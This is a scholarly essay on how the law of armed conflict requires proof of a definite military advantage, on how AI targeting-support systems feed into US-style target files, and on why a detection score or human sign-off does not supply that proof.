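# Evidence of Military Advantage When AI Systems Recommend Targets

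## The legal rule, the targeting process and the AI tools

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, divides objects in a war zone into military objectives, which a party to the conflict may attack, and civilian objects, which it may not. This distinction comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on protecting victims of war. A force that wants to strike a bridge, depot or factory has to establish that the target is a military objective. Some armed forces now do part of that work with artificial intelligence software that picks objects out of imagery, proposes them as targets, ranks them or writes descriptions of them.

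### Article 52 and the duty to verify

Under Article 52(2) of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 1977), an object must meet two conditions to be a military objective. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it, wholly or in part, must also be an act that, "in the circumstances ruling at the time, offers a definite military advantage".

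An ammunition depot contributes to military action by its nature, a mountain pass perhaps by its location. "Use" refers to what people do with an object now, and "purpose" to what they intend to do with it later. In an invented example, an AI system proposes as a target a workshop on the edge of a town that repairs tractors and harvesters. The workshop is not military by nature, but it could qualify by use if its fitters also repair army trucks. Destroying it would still have to offer a definite military advantage, which an attacker may find hard to identify if the army has a dozen other workshops standing idle nearby. Lawyers disagree about how much the word "definite" demands, but the date matters on any reading because the advantage must be judged in the circumstances at the time.

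Article 52(1) makes every object outside this definition a civilian object, so there is no middle category for things that merely look suspicious. Under Article 52(3), if an object normally serves civilian purposes (the treaty's examples include houses, schools and places of worship) and there is doubt whether it is being used to contribute to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. This presumption would cover the workshop, since repairing tractors is civilian work. It applies only to the first half of the test. A similar presumption for the second half is hardly necessary, because an object whose destruction offers no definite advantage already falls outside the definition.

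Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), anyone who plans or approves an attack must take every feasible step to verify that the target meets the definition in Article 52(2) and has no special protection. Because the duty refers to the whole definition, it covers the expected military advantage as well as the identity of the building. Queguiner points out in the *International Review of the Red Cross* that the attacker owes only the precautions that are feasible, which in practice depends on the time and means available. After the decision to attack, paragraph 2(b) still requires the attacker to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military.

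The United States never ratified the Protocol, but most lawyers treat the definition as customary law, which arises from general practice and binds states whether or not they joined the treaty. *Definition of military objectives*, an entry in the *Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*, takes this view and applies the rule to civil wars as well as wars between states. In the 2003 Galić case, a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal relied on the definition and called it "widely accepted", in a passage reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, a legal-resources organisation. Later treaties, including protocols on mines and incendiary weapons, repeat the definition almost word for word.

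Military advantage also matters under the separate rule of proportionality. Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) forbid an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage anticipated. The definition of a military objective determines whether an object qualifies as a target, while proportionality weighs a planned attack and requires estimates of both harm and advantage. According to the ICRC's online casebook, a force may aim only at lawful targets, and even then the incidental harm may not be excessive. Low expected harm therefore cannot make up for a missing advantage. Bombing the workshop at night, with nobody near it, is still unlawful if the workshop is not a military objective. Conversely, an attack on a headquarters that is clearly a military objective may be unlawful because of the expected harm to families living upstairs.

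### The targeting cycle

Military staffs apply these rules within a set targeting process. *Joint Publication 3-60*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's September 2018 doctrine for targeting that involves more than one service, describes the American version as a cycle of six phases that can overlap and repeat. The Joint Chiefs' *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart of March 2025, still lists a publication with that number, but readers need a government access card for the current texts, so the edition in force may differ in detail.

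In phase 1, the joint force commander sets the objectives, the priorities among targets, the criteria for identifying them and the limits on what subordinates may do, and decides who else may validate targets. The staff agree on measures for judging later whether an attack had the intended effect. Assessing military advantage starts with this phase, because an attack has to benefit some operation.

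Phase 2, target development, produces most of the evidence. Intelligence analysts and targeting officers ("targeteers" in American usage) begin with a system such as the enemy's fuel supply or air defence and work down to individual objects. According to the Joint Chiefs, an object matters mainly because of its relation to the rest of its system. The staff estimate how much the object contributes, how soon its loss would have an effect, how fast the enemy could repair it and how much disruption it could absorb and still function. They open a file on each possible target (an "electronic target folder" in American doctrine) and add to it until it holds enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for an attack.

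Before an object goes on a target list, the commander can ask intelligence agencies to vet it, which means checking that the information about it is accurate. Commanders request vetting when the risk of mischaracterisation is high or the object may be dual-use, meaning that it serves both civilians and the military. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every object because that would strain the agencies and draw effort away from difficult cases. The commander keeps the authority to attack even if the agencies' reply is unfavourable.

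Validation comes next. A board or similar body decides whether the target fits the commander's guidance and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a force may use its weapons. The commander is responsible for the result. Components of the force then nominate validated targets for a given period, and the commander approves a prioritized list. The legal adviser, called the staff judge advocate in American forces, has no separate phase but advises the commander and staff on target recommendations and decisions throughout. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, warns that calling something a "target" does not mean that a force may lawfully engage it, and that a legal assessment must come before any engagement.

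Phase 3 is capabilities analysis, in which planners compare the available means and estimate their effects, including expected civilian harm. The commander considers that estimate when judging proportionality, but the Joint Chiefs insist that a decision to strike where civilians may die cannot rest on a numerical process alone. In phase 4, planners match forces to targets, and the commander approves, changes or rejects the list. The intelligence agencies should have another chance to raise concerns at this stage, especially if much time has passed since validation.

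In phase 5, the units plan and carry out their missions. The doctrine requires another check that each planned target still contributes to the objectives, and this is when Article 57(2)(b) is most likely to matter. In phase 6, combat assessment, analysts assess what the attack achieved and use the result in the next round of targeting.

This sequence fits targets that a staff has known about for some time. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear, or become available, during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours. The Joint Chiefs ask for the same general standard of diligence but accept a less detailed file before the attack. If a drone operator notices army trucks at the workshop at noon and the staff want to strike by two, the written case for the military advantage may be only a few lines long.

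### What the AI tools put out

Military staffs used computers for such work long before the current systems. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a review from the University of Southern Denmark, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) contrast older software with newer systems. Older software follows rules written by a programmer, so the same input always gives the same output. They give the example of calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The newer systems learn statistical patterns from large datasets, and people often find it hard to trace how an input led to an output. In targeting, an AI decision-support system is software of this newer kind that proposes, ranks or describes targets or courses of action while a human formally decides.

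The review covers the American Project Maven, systems that the parties to the war in Ukraine reportedly use, and Israeli systems such as Gospel. Product names are a poor guide to evidence because one product may do several jobs and outsiders rarely know which. Nadibaidze and colleagues concede that, without privileged access, it is difficult to identify such a system's precise role in a particular use of force. Sorting the tools by their output is more useful, and the workshop serves as the example.

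| Output | In the workshop case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A box on a satellite image with the label "military truck" and a score | Whose truck it is, and why it is there |
| Fused picture | A map that joins the image to phone intercepts and vehicle tracks | Whether the sources are independent, and whether they concern the same place |
| Nomination | The workshop's appearance on a list of proposed targets | Which parts of the legal definition, if any, the selection criteria cover |
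| Ranking | The workshop's position, fourth of sixty | Whether "higher" means more certain, more valuable or easier to strike |
| Drafted text | A paragraph that calls the workshop a repair hub for an armoured brigade | Whether each statement has a source behind it |

The outputs feed one another, so a false label on one image can pass into the fused picture, raise the workshop's ranking and appear in the draft as a confident statement, with no sign that it began as a guess about a truck. Article 57(3) requires an attacker who can choose between several objectives for a similar advantage to pick the one that endangers civilians least. A ranking that reflects only military value does not help with that choice.

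The stage at which an AI output enters the targeting cycle also matters. Detections and nominations tend to arrive at the start of phase 2, and the rest of the target file is then built around them. Because vetting is optional, a machine's nomination can reach the validation board without an outside check on the facts, and the board would then be judging only whether the target is lawful as described. In dynamic targeting, the detection may come minutes before the decision, with little else in the file.

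### Why a human decision does not settle the evidence

For every tool in the table, a person formally decides whether to attack. This establishes who bears responsibility and separates these systems from autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without further human intervention. An officer's approval proves that somebody accepted the case for the target, but it doesn't strengthen that case. If the officer saw only the system's label, score and summary, the approval adds no information about the workshop beyond what the system supplied.

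Nadibaidze and colleagues doubt that the arrangement ensures scrutiny. They warn that the people involved may not always think critically enough during targeting, and they do not assume that a "support" system actually supports its user. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking automation bias. Defenders of the tools can fairly reply that speed and scale may bring humanitarian as well as strategic benefits, which the review also notes, and that an analyst working alone from a blurred photograph makes mistakes too. These are reasons to use such a system, but they do not show that a particular approval was based on more than its output. Article 57 places the duty to verify on the people who plan or decide on an attack, whatever software they use.

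A harder problem is that the system's score does not measure military advantage, however carefully someone reads the screen. Suppose the system gives the trucks in the workshop yard a score of 0.93. The score measures how closely the pixels resemble the military trucks in the system's training examples. Even if the label is correct, the legal test depends on what an attack on the workshop would achieve now. Somebody therefore has to find out whether the fitters are repairing the trucks or the drivers have merely parked there, whether the work is still going on, and what the enemy would be unable to do next week if it stopped. A fused picture or a drafted paragraph may contain information on those points, but only if a source supplied it.

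## What must be proved for an object to offer a definite military advantage

Finding out what the fitters in the workshop are doing, and what the enemy would lose without them, involves several questions of fact that Article 52(2) combines in one sentence. Evidence that answers one question often has no bearing on another, so anyone who builds or reviews a target file has to answer each one separately.

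### Five propositions

An object fits the definition only if five propositions about it are true. The propositions about identity, function and contribution cover what "effective contribution" requires, and those about impairment and benefit cover what "definite military advantage" requires. The table shows how they apply to the workshop.

| Proposition | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
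| Identity: the object is what the attacker takes it to be | Recent images and a second source place the repair shop at these coordinates | The army trucks stand in the yard of the haulage firm next door |
| Function: it does the work attributed to it now, or the enemy intends it to | Footage over several days shows fitters working on army trucks | The last army truck left five weeks ago |
| Contribution: that work supports the enemy's military action | The repaired trucks carry ammunition to a brigade | The army has sold the trucks to farmers |
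| Impairment: the attack would stop or hinder the work | The only heavy lifts in the district are inside | The fitters use hand tools and could move the same afternoon |
| Benefit: this would help the attacker militarily in present circumstances | The brigade needs the trucks for an assault this week | A dozen idle workshops could take over by morning |

Identity must be proved for the particular building. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides the duty to verify into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law and individuating it, or settling exactly which person or object the force will attack. He argues that the duty applies to that actual person or object. Sari is writing about weapons that select targets themselves, but the point also holds for software that only recommends them. Even if a system correctly finds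 that a certain type of workshop in the region tends to repair army vehicles, the staff would still have to show that the workshop it recommends does so.

Evidence of an object's function must be current. A building on an Iranian naval base had become a girls' school years before an American missile hit it at Minab in February 2026, but intelligence still labelled it a military site. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) bases its criticism of the strike partly on the phrase "circumstances ruling at the time", which requires the attacker to assess the object's present status. An attacker who relies on future use needs evidence of what the enemy intends, such as an order, a contract or building work. The possibility of military use is not enough, because almost any civilian object has it. The commentary in the ICRC's *Draft Additional Protocols*, the 1973 text from which governments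 negotiated the treaty, gives the example of a school that an army can turn into a barracks.

Innocent explanations matter most when assessing an object's function and contribution. The drivers may have parked at the workshop because it has the only large yard in town. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, an article on how military intelligence can inform legal decisions, lists possible alternative explanations, the credibility of sources and the remaining uncertainties among the evidence a commander needs to weigh.

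Proving impairment requires showing what would happen to the work if the building were destroyed. In the Gotovina case, which concerned the shelling of towns in Croatia, prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal argued that the advantage anticipated from an attack is the target's value adjusted for the likelihood of neutralising or destroying it. An assessment of benefit must also include the attacker's own losses. Experts whom the ICRC convened to discuss proportionality noted that a tactical success can have negative strategic effects, and some of them would weigh positive and negative effects together to decide whether an attack offers any advantage. If townspeople have been reporting enemy movements to the attacker and would stop after the workshop burned, the file should include that.

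All five propositions must be true, so the doubts about each one compound. Suppose a staff is 90 per cent sure of identity and 90 per cent sure of each later proposition, assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Real files seldom contain such numbers, but a staff that feels fairly confident at every step can easily be too confident about the whole. The detection score of 0.93 for the trucks covers only a small part of what must be proved.

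### What "definite" means

Several other formulas preceded the word "definite". The ICRC's 1956 draft rules excluded an object if destroying it offered "no military advantage". In 1969 the Institute of International Law, an association of scholars, proposed a much stricter test, under which the advantage had to be "substantial, specific and immediate". The ICRC's 1973 draft used "distinct and substantial". According to its commentary, this meant that the destruction had to be linked to current military operations and affect them significantly, and that the attack should not take place if either condition was not met.

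The governments that negotiated the treaty between 1974 and 1977 replaced both words with "definite". In its 1987 commentary on the Protocols, the ICRC explains that an attack is not legitimate if it offers only potential or indeterminate advantages, and that those who order it need sufficient information about the advantage. Bothe, Partsch and Solf, who took part in the negotiations, also took the word to exclude hypothetical and speculative gains.

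On this reading, "definite" concerns how clearly the attacker can identify the advantage, not how large it is. The ICRC's experts noted that the advantage need not be significant, and that even a small one could make an attack lawful where the only expected incidental harm was minimal damage to property. The removal of "substantial" from the draft supports them, but only modestly, because they also found that the negotiators had no shared understanding of such adjectives and had not agreed whether "concrete" differed from "definite". A target description such as "the brigade will have six fewer trucks on Thursday" therefore describes a small but definite advantage, while "degrades enemy logistics" sounds far more important but may describe nothing that anyone could check.

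An advantage can be "definite" without being guaranteed. The experts accepted that an attacker will rarely be certain of success, given incomplete information and enemy countermeasures. Some held that both the size and the likelihood of the advantage matter, so a large gain can make up for some doubt. They also suggested that even a huge advantage does not count if it is extremely unlikely to materialise. This uncertainty about results is different from uncertainty about the nature of the target. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) observes that lawyers tend to discuss uncertainty about the target as a threshold of being "certain enough".

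The proportionality rule uses a different phrase, "concrete and direct", which the 1987 commentary treats as stricter than "definite". Other commentators consider "concrete" and "definite" roughly equivalent and think the stricter requirement comes from "direct", meaning without an intervening condition or agency. The difference could matter for the workshop, because an advantage that arrives only after several other events might be definite enough to make the building a military objective but still count for little against the expected deaths of people living next to it.

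Software may change how staffs apply words such as "definite". *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a chapter from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that the use of AI leads to a "mechanisation" of rules whose terms are relatively indeterminate. For example, a number with two decimal places looks definite, so a busy board could accept it in place of a statement of what the enemy would lose.

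### Whether contribution proves advantage

Some practitioners regard the second half of the test as nearly automatic. If an object helps the enemy's military action, they argue, destroying it removes that help, and what weakens one side in a war usually benefits the other. The argument is strongest for weapons. The ICRC's experts considered enemy missile launch pads when the attacker already has a defence system that stops most of the missiles. They thought destroying the pads would still offer a military advantage, since the attacker would have to defeat the threat anyway. They added that a contrary rule would perversely leave a state that had protected its civilians well with fewer lawful ways to fight back.

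The treaty's text, however, suggests that an object must meet both conditions, since it joins them with "and". The 1973 commentary likewise called the elements of its own draft cumulative. Under the 1956 rules, even an object from a category of recognised military importance was not a military objective if its destruction offered no advantage in the circumstances. An object can contribute to military action without its destruction offering an advantage. For example, a bridge over which an enemy army is leaving the country contributes to that army's movement, but an attacker who wants the army gone has no reason to destroy it, and one who will soon need the bridge has a reason to leave it intact. Redundancy can also remove the advantage, as with the dozen idle workshops.

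The advantage of attacking an object can also come from something other than the object's contribution to enemy operations. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies bombed bridges, fuel dumps and airfields around the Pas de Calais. These objects helped the German forces there, but the main advantage the Allies expected was convincing the Germans that the invasion would come at Calais. The evidence for that advantage was in the deception plan, and data on fuel stocks could not have proved it.

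Contribution is therefore evidence of advantage, but how strong it is depends on the object. Knowing that a vehicle is a working enemy tank is nearly enough to show that attacking it offers a definite military advantage. Knowing that a farm-machinery workshop does some army repairs is much weaker evidence, because the repairs could be done elsewhere and may be a small share of the workshop's work. For civilian objects in military use, a file that covers only contribution leaves out the two propositions most likely to fail.

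### One strike or the attack as a whole

If a dozen idle workshops could take over the work of one that is destroyed, a staff might plan to hit all thirteen. Each strike alone would achieve little, but together they could leave the brigade without repairs for a month. The staff may count this combined effect only if the law measures advantage across the attack as a whole, not strike by strike.

When they ratified the Protocol, ten states (Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain and the United Kingdom) declared that they would measure the expected advantage over the whole attack and not piece by piece. The American *Law of War Manual* contains a similar statement. The ICRC's 1987 commentary describes the declarations as redundant, since anyone would have to judge a concerted attack in many places as a whole. The Lieber Institute's *An Operational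 Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* gives the example of an operation that includes simultaneous air strikes on the enemy's communications, where the commander can judge each strike in the context of the operation.

Experts disagree about how much "the whole" includes. Noam Neuman has argued for counting the advantage of the military campaign to which the attack belongs. Knut Dörmann, Yoram Dinstein and Kenneth Watkin insist on a finite operation with defined limits, and the ICRC's experts also thought the whole had to be finite. Several of the ICRC's experts added that an attacker must identify how the particular attack contributes to victory and may not count victory itself, because victory would seem to outweigh any civilian harm. In the Galić case, the trial chamber assessed at least one incident on its own, the shelling of a football tournament in Sarajevo. It found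 the expected harm to a crowd of about 200, many of them children, clearly excessive even though a significant number of soldiers were there.

Most of this argument concerns proportionality. One of the experts maintained that "military advantage" means the same thing throughout the rules on attacks. The opposite view would be awkward to apply, because a strike would have one advantage when a lawyer classified the target and a different one when the commander weighed the harm.

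The finite-operation reading is easier to defend. It still lets the staff count the effect of all thirteen strikes, provided the operation exists. The file would need to contain a plan, written before the strike, that names the workshops, explains how they are related and sets a limit in time or area. If the commander approves only three of the thirteen, the expected advantage shrinks and the staff have to reassess it. An AI system does not create such an operation by listing thirteen workshops, because they may have nothing in common except the features the software looked for.

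### Objects that sustain the war economy

The United States reads "military action" more widely than most states do. The *Law of War Manual* holds that an object can qualify because it contributes to the enemy's war-fighting, war-supporting or war-sustaining capability. American lawyers often cite the cotton that Union forces burned during the Civil War, because cotton exports paid for Confederate weapons. The same reasoning would cover the oil trucks and cash stores of Islamic State that American aircraft attacked in 2015 and 2016. Its fighters also used some of the oil as fuel, and that oil would qualify even on a narrower view.

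The ICRC rejects the wider reading. It holds that an object must contribute to military action, and that earning money a government may later spend on its army is too remote a contribution. Dinstein, who accepts much of the American approach to targeting, also thinks "war-sustaining" goes too far. The ICRC raised an early version of the concern in its 1973 commentary, in a passage about people. It argued that activities supporting the war effort must not count as taking part in hostilities, because in modern war every activity of a nation contributes in some way, "and even the people's morale plays its part". The same holds for objects, since even a bakery contributes through the taxes it pays to a belligerent.

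Supporters of the American position make a serious argument that some armed groups depend on one source of income, and that cutting it may weaken their forces more, and with less bloodshed, than fighting them in towns. The word "effectively" in that position is meant to exclude businesses such as a bakery. But cotton contributes to the fighting only through a sale, a payment, a purchase of arms and a delivery, and the enemy can find a substitute at each stage. One participant at the ICRC's meeting proposed that a "direct" advantage should follow from the attack in a single causal step. Several others objected that commanders look at the whole situation and that armed forces would resist such a metric. Without some limit on the number of steps, though, it's hard to say which businesses in a country at war would be protected from attack.

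The dispute concerns only contribution, so an attacker who wins it must still prove impairment and benefit. An army with a year's pay in the bank may not feel the loss of an oil field before the war ends. On the ICRC's reading, it would not matter if the enemy took a tenth of the workshop's profits in tax. On the American reading, the attacker would have to show what the money buys and when the shortage would reach the front, which nobody could do for a single workshop.

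### Political and morale effects

The advantage must be military, but lawyers disagree about what counts as military. The 1987 commentary counts only gaining ground and destroying or weakening enemy armed forces. Harvard's manual on air and missile warfare includes any consequence that directly enhances friendly operations or hinders the enemy's. The American manual mentions denying the enemy the use of an object, improving the attacking force's security and diverting enemy resources. The ICRC's experts also preferred a broad understanding, and their examples include protecting one's own troops and causing the enemy to expose itself.

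The Harvard manual does not count advantages that are solely political, psychological, economic, financial, social or moral as military advantages. Lawyers generally agree that lowering civilian morale is not a military advantage, and Michael Schmitt excludes even forcing the enemy to the negotiating table. The experts separated the strategic from the political level, and used "strategic" for widespread military effects that weaken the enemy's ability to fight across a theatre of war. By that definition, destroying a national air-defence headquarters offers a military advantage, but the government's embarrassment over the loss does not count towards it.

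The experts allowed an attack to have political benefits so long as the attacker can state a separate military advantage. A sceptic can object that the distinction between military and political advantage is artificial, because states fight wars for political ends and an enemy usually stops when its leaders decide to stop. This is true of wars as a whole, but applied to individual attacks it would also justify bombing a popular football stadium, which might hasten a decision to negotiate. The file on the workshop might include a claim that destroying it would discourage other firms from taking army contracts. A reviewer should strike out that claim and see whether the rest still supports the attack.

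### Three cases: Hirgigo, Mostar and Belgrade

Ethiopian aircraft bombed the Hirgigo power station, near the Eritrean port of Massawa, on 28 May 2000. Eritrea sought compensation before the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, an arbitral tribunal the two states had set up after their war, and lost this claim in December 2005. The dispute concerned the plant's function, not its identity, because it was almost complete but had not yet gone into service. The majority relied on the plant's "purpose", reasoning that a state at war need not wait for the enemy to start using an object that will contribute to military action once it is in operation.

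On contribution, the majority relied on a generalisation. It held that power stations usually matter enough to a country's wartime communications, transport and industry to be military objectives, with exceptions such as a plant known to supply only hospitals. The evidence specific to Hirgigo was that it would serve an area with a major port and a naval facility. On benefit, the majority went further than most of the lawyers quoted above. It assessed the advantage in relation to the whole armed conflict at that time, and it treated the plant's economic importance as evidence of advantage because Ethiopia was trying to force Eritrea to end the war. Because the majority accepted pressure to make peace as a military advantage, it did not need to establish how soon the new electricity would have reached the navy. Commissioner Hans van Houtte dissented. The award is the main authority for a generous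 reading of benefit, but it is a weak model for a file because much the same reasoning would justify attacking any large power plant in a country that the attacker wants to force to make peace.

The Old Bridge of Mostar, a sixteenth-century Ottoman bridge in Bosnia, collapsed on 9 November 1993 after tanks of the Croatian Defence Council had shelled it. In *Prlić*, a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal found in 2013 that the bridge was a military target at the time. It relied on specific evidence that the Bosnian army was using the bridge to move soldiers and supplies to the front line, and that losing the bridge cut off almost every means of doing so. These findings cover all five propositions, including impairment and benefit. But the bridge was also vital to Muslim civilians on the far bank, and the majority of the chamber held that the harm to them was disproportionate to the expected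 military advantage. The chamber convicted the accused of wanton destruction not justified by military necessity.

In 2017 the appeals chamber reversed that conclusion, with Judge Fausto Pocar dissenting. The majority reasoned that because the bridge was a military target, its destruction offered a definite military advantage, and that the destruction could not in itself be wanton and without military necessity. The majority thus inferred advantage from the bridge's contribution to military action. The inference did little to weaken the finding on advantage in Mostar, because the trial chamber had already recorded how losing the bridge affected the Bosnian army's supplies. It would be much less safe for a bridge with three others beside it. The majority's reasoning also concerned the elements of one crime, so it does not establish that an attack on a military objective satisfies the separate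 rule of proportionality.

On 23 April 1999, during the war over Kosovo, NATO bombed the studios of the state broadcaster RTS in central Belgrade. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the tribunal's prosecutor estimated that the attack killed between 10 and 17 people. NATO had justified the attack on the grounds that the broadcaster's facilities were part of the Yugoslav military communications network and that its programmes were part of the government's propaganda. In its report of June 2000, the committee accepted the communications reason as lawful. It doubted that propaganda alone would have been enough, and it denied that civilian morale is a legitimate military objective. It treated propaganda as a secondary aim and recommended no investigation.

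The evidence of impairment was weak. Broadcasting apparently resumed within hours, and the committee thought NATO had realised that any interruption would be brief, which raised the question of how much advantage there was to set against those deaths. The committee responded by treating the studios as part of an integrated attack on many objects, including relay towers and control buildings, and assessing the advantage across the whole network. The whole-attack argument allows this for a finite operation of that kind. But the committee worked largely from public documents and NATO's own statements, and it was advising on whether to open an investigation, not trying a case. Its report is good authority for excluding morale but poor evidence that the strike on the studios impaired military communications. Showing that would require records of what traffic passed through the building and for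 how long it stopped.

### People on a list and the houses they live in

The Protocol's definition of a military objective requires a definite military advantage "in so far as objects are concerned", and no equivalent sentence sets this requirement for attacks on soldiers. In a war between states, members of the armed forces are lawful targets because of their status, apart from medical and religious personnel and anyone who has surrendered or is out of the fight through capture or wounds. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. In civil wars, where fighters have no formal combatant status, the ICRC looks for a continuous combat function in an armed group, while the United States relies more on membership.

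The law treats objects and people differently because a soldier's status lasts until he leaves the army or drops out of the fight, while a building is not in itself part of either side's forces and can change from workshop to repair depot and back within a week. The difference is not absolute. In 2009 guidance, the ICRC argued that force against a person who may lawfully be attacked should still not exceed what is actually necessary, though many military lawyers reject this position. If an attack on a person is likely to harm civilians, proportionality also requires the commander to weigh that harm against the concrete and direct advantage of killing that person, so the person's rank and role matter.

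Some AI systems list people. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) cites press reports that Lavender, an Israeli system, marked men in Gaza as suspected militants. When a force bombs a house based on such a list, the attack can be described in two ways, which require different evidence.

The force may say that the person was the target and the house incidental damage. It then needs evidence showing who he was, why the law allowed an attack on him, and that he was at home when the bomb fell. The expected harm to the house and everyone else in it counts as civilian harm, to be weighed against the expected military advantage. His presence is a separate fact with its own probability. In an example from the ICRC's meeting, a 50 per cent chance that an enemy commander is inside a building that is already a military objective adds to the expected advantage, but less than confirmed presence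 would.

The force may instead say that the house itself was the target. All five propositions then apply to the house, along with the presumption in Article 52(3), which expressly covers dwellings. A house that serves as a command post or a weapons store can meet the test. Lawyers disagree about a house where a fighter only sleeps. Some compare it to a barracks and regard it as a military objective while he is there, while others regard it as a family home because the other residents have not used it for military purposes.

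A person's name on a target list provides none of the evidence needed to justify attacking his house. The system's score shows, at most, how closely his phone contacts, movements or other data resemble those of known fighters. The dangerous step is a clerical one, in which a database entry about a man becomes an entry about an address, with "residence of operative" listed as the target type. If he is out that evening, the strike cannot be justified as an attack on him or on the house, because without him the house has no military function to impair.

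## Writing the expected advantage into the target file

The required entries in a target file largely determine whether it distinguishes a man from his address, or a workshop's repairs from the benefit of stopping them. The most detailed public model is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), an American instruction numbered CJCSI 3370.01B and dated 6 May 2016. It merged three earlier documents on target development, target graphics and intelligence data. Although marked "For Official Use Only", it appeared online that November. Aftergood (2016) drew attention to it in a post for the Federation of American Scientists, and Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* reported that the Pentagon wasn't sure how it got there.

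The 2016 instruction stayed in use for some years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) updated their general targeting doctrine to match it, and a Department of Defense instruction cited both the 2016 instruction and a law from December 2019. Neither reference shows that the 2016 text is still in force. A later edition may exist but not be public, so anyone working under American rules should check the current text before relying on details from this one.

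To see how the entries work, suppose an AI system nominates the farm-machinery workshop at the edge of the town. According to the system's draft summary, the fitters repair armoured vehicles and return about 12 a week to a brigade defending a river line. The attacker plans to cross that river in 10 days. The newest image of the site is nine months old, and the only other source is a telephone call the attacker intercepted three weeks ago.

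### What each entry records

The instruction divides targets into facilities, individuals, virtual targets such as websites, equipment, and organisations. The workshop is a facility. Its file goes through basic, intermediate and advanced stages. Analysts write most of the legal case at the intermediate stage, which a file must reach before vetting. The advanced stage mainly covers weapons, aimpoints and damage estimates. Each entry is a short free-text note, called a remark, in a national database.

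The table sets the main entries against the five propositions that an attacker has to prove: identity, function, contribution, impairment and benefit.

| Entry | What analysts write | Proposition it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Layout, size and features that distinguish the site from its neighbours | Identity | Whether anyone repairs anything there |
| Functional characterisation | What the target does for the enemy, with any civilian use alongside | Function, and part of contribution | Whether the work is still going on |
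| Significance | The target's value to the enemy | Contribution | What the attacker would gain |
| Expectation statement | The consequences of engaging the target | Impairment and benefit | Whether the attack would succeed, and whether the gain is military |
| Sources | Serial number, originator and date of each report | Any of the five | Which report supports which sentence |
| Confidence level | A rating for the whole remark | Any of the five | Which claim in the remark is the doubtful one |
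| Date of last information | When an analyst wrote or revised the remark | None | The age of the intelligence |
| Intelligence gaps | What the staff do not know | Doubts about any of the five | Everything, if the analyst leaves it out |

Significance is the easiest entry to mistake for military advantage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define it as the target's value to the adversary and tell analysts not to repeat the function or the expectation statement there. A proper significance entry for the workshop would be "the nearest heavy repair shop to the brigade", which would still be true if the attacker had cancelled the crossing and no longer cared how many vehicles the brigade had.

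Keeping the entries separate helps a reviewer compare them. The instruction's sample file covers an air-defence relay centre in an invented Country X. The significance entry describes the centre as one of six, operating in parallel with a higher command post. According to the expectation statement, no other site can take over the centre's early-warning function. Both could be true, but a reviewer who read only one would get a misleading idea of what the enemy would lose.

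The functional characterisation has to identify a dual-use facility as such. Under the instruction, a facility is dual-use only if its civilian function continues alongside the military one, so a building that the enemy has taken over completely does not count. The workshop would count if the fitters still mend tractors. The entry is poorly suited to recording doubt, though, because efficient vetting limits a staff to one description and one functional characterisation of each target. If an analyst thinks the vehicles in the yard belong to farmers, that doubt can go only into optional remarks or a vetting agency's comment.

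Redundancy is also hard to see from a single file. The instruction leaves it to an earlier study of the whole system, called a target system analysis. When software nominates a building directly from imagery, the staff may have no such study, and so no count of the other workshops.

### The five questions of the expectation statement

The expectation statement carries most of the case for a definite military advantage. It has to answer five questions:

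1. How would the enemy's system or capability change if the attack affected the target's function as planned?
2. How large would the effect on that system be?
3. How long would the target take to recover its function?
4. What distinct military or political advantage or disadvantage would the joint force expect, in the short or long term?
5. How would the enemy react to the loss?

These questions come closer to the test in Article 52(2) than any other part of the file. Asking about disadvantages also makes the staff consider how the attack could harm their own side. But an answer can follow the instruction without meeting the legal test.

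Because of the words "as planned", the first question covers only a successful attack, and none of the five questions covers the likelihood of success. Planners estimate that likelihood later, when they look at the available means, so a lawyer who reads the expectation statement at the intermediate stage sees the benefit of a successful attack but not the likelihood of failure.

The third question is about how long the target would take to recover, but the legal test depends on how long the enemy would feel the loss. In the sample file for the relay centre, the site needs three to six weeks to recover, but the enemy could have portable radars in place within 7 to 10 days, so the attacker would benefit for about a week. A reader has to combine the answers to the third and fifth questions to work this out.

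Only the fourth question covers benefit to the attacker, and it allows "political" advantage. Most lawyers read the treaty to mean that a political gain cannot make an object a military objective. The simplest fix is to limit the question to military advantage and record political effects elsewhere. Political costs can still be a good reason for a commander not to attack a lawful target. The instruction has a separate remark for collateral effects, where the sample files mention bad publicity and strained alliances.

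The sample answers are weaker than the question. In four of the five sample files, the military or political advantages and disadvantages are "currently unknown". The fifth, for a network router, describes some delay to missile launches but offers only a guess that there may be little political impact. The samples are meant to show the format, and their invented country provides no campaign from which to derive an advantage, but analysts copy samples. An "unknown" in the fourth answer means that the staff have not yet found the definite advantage that the law requires, and a file in that state should not support an attack.

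### Confidence, dates and gaps

An analyst sets the confidence level for each remark by hand. If the analyst does not choose one, the database enters "Truth Cannot Be Judged". This default is cautious, but a reader cannot tell whether the analyst found the evidence inconclusive or skipped the field. Each remark also gets only one rating, even though an expectation statement may combine a well-supported estimate of repair time with a guess about the enemy's reaction.

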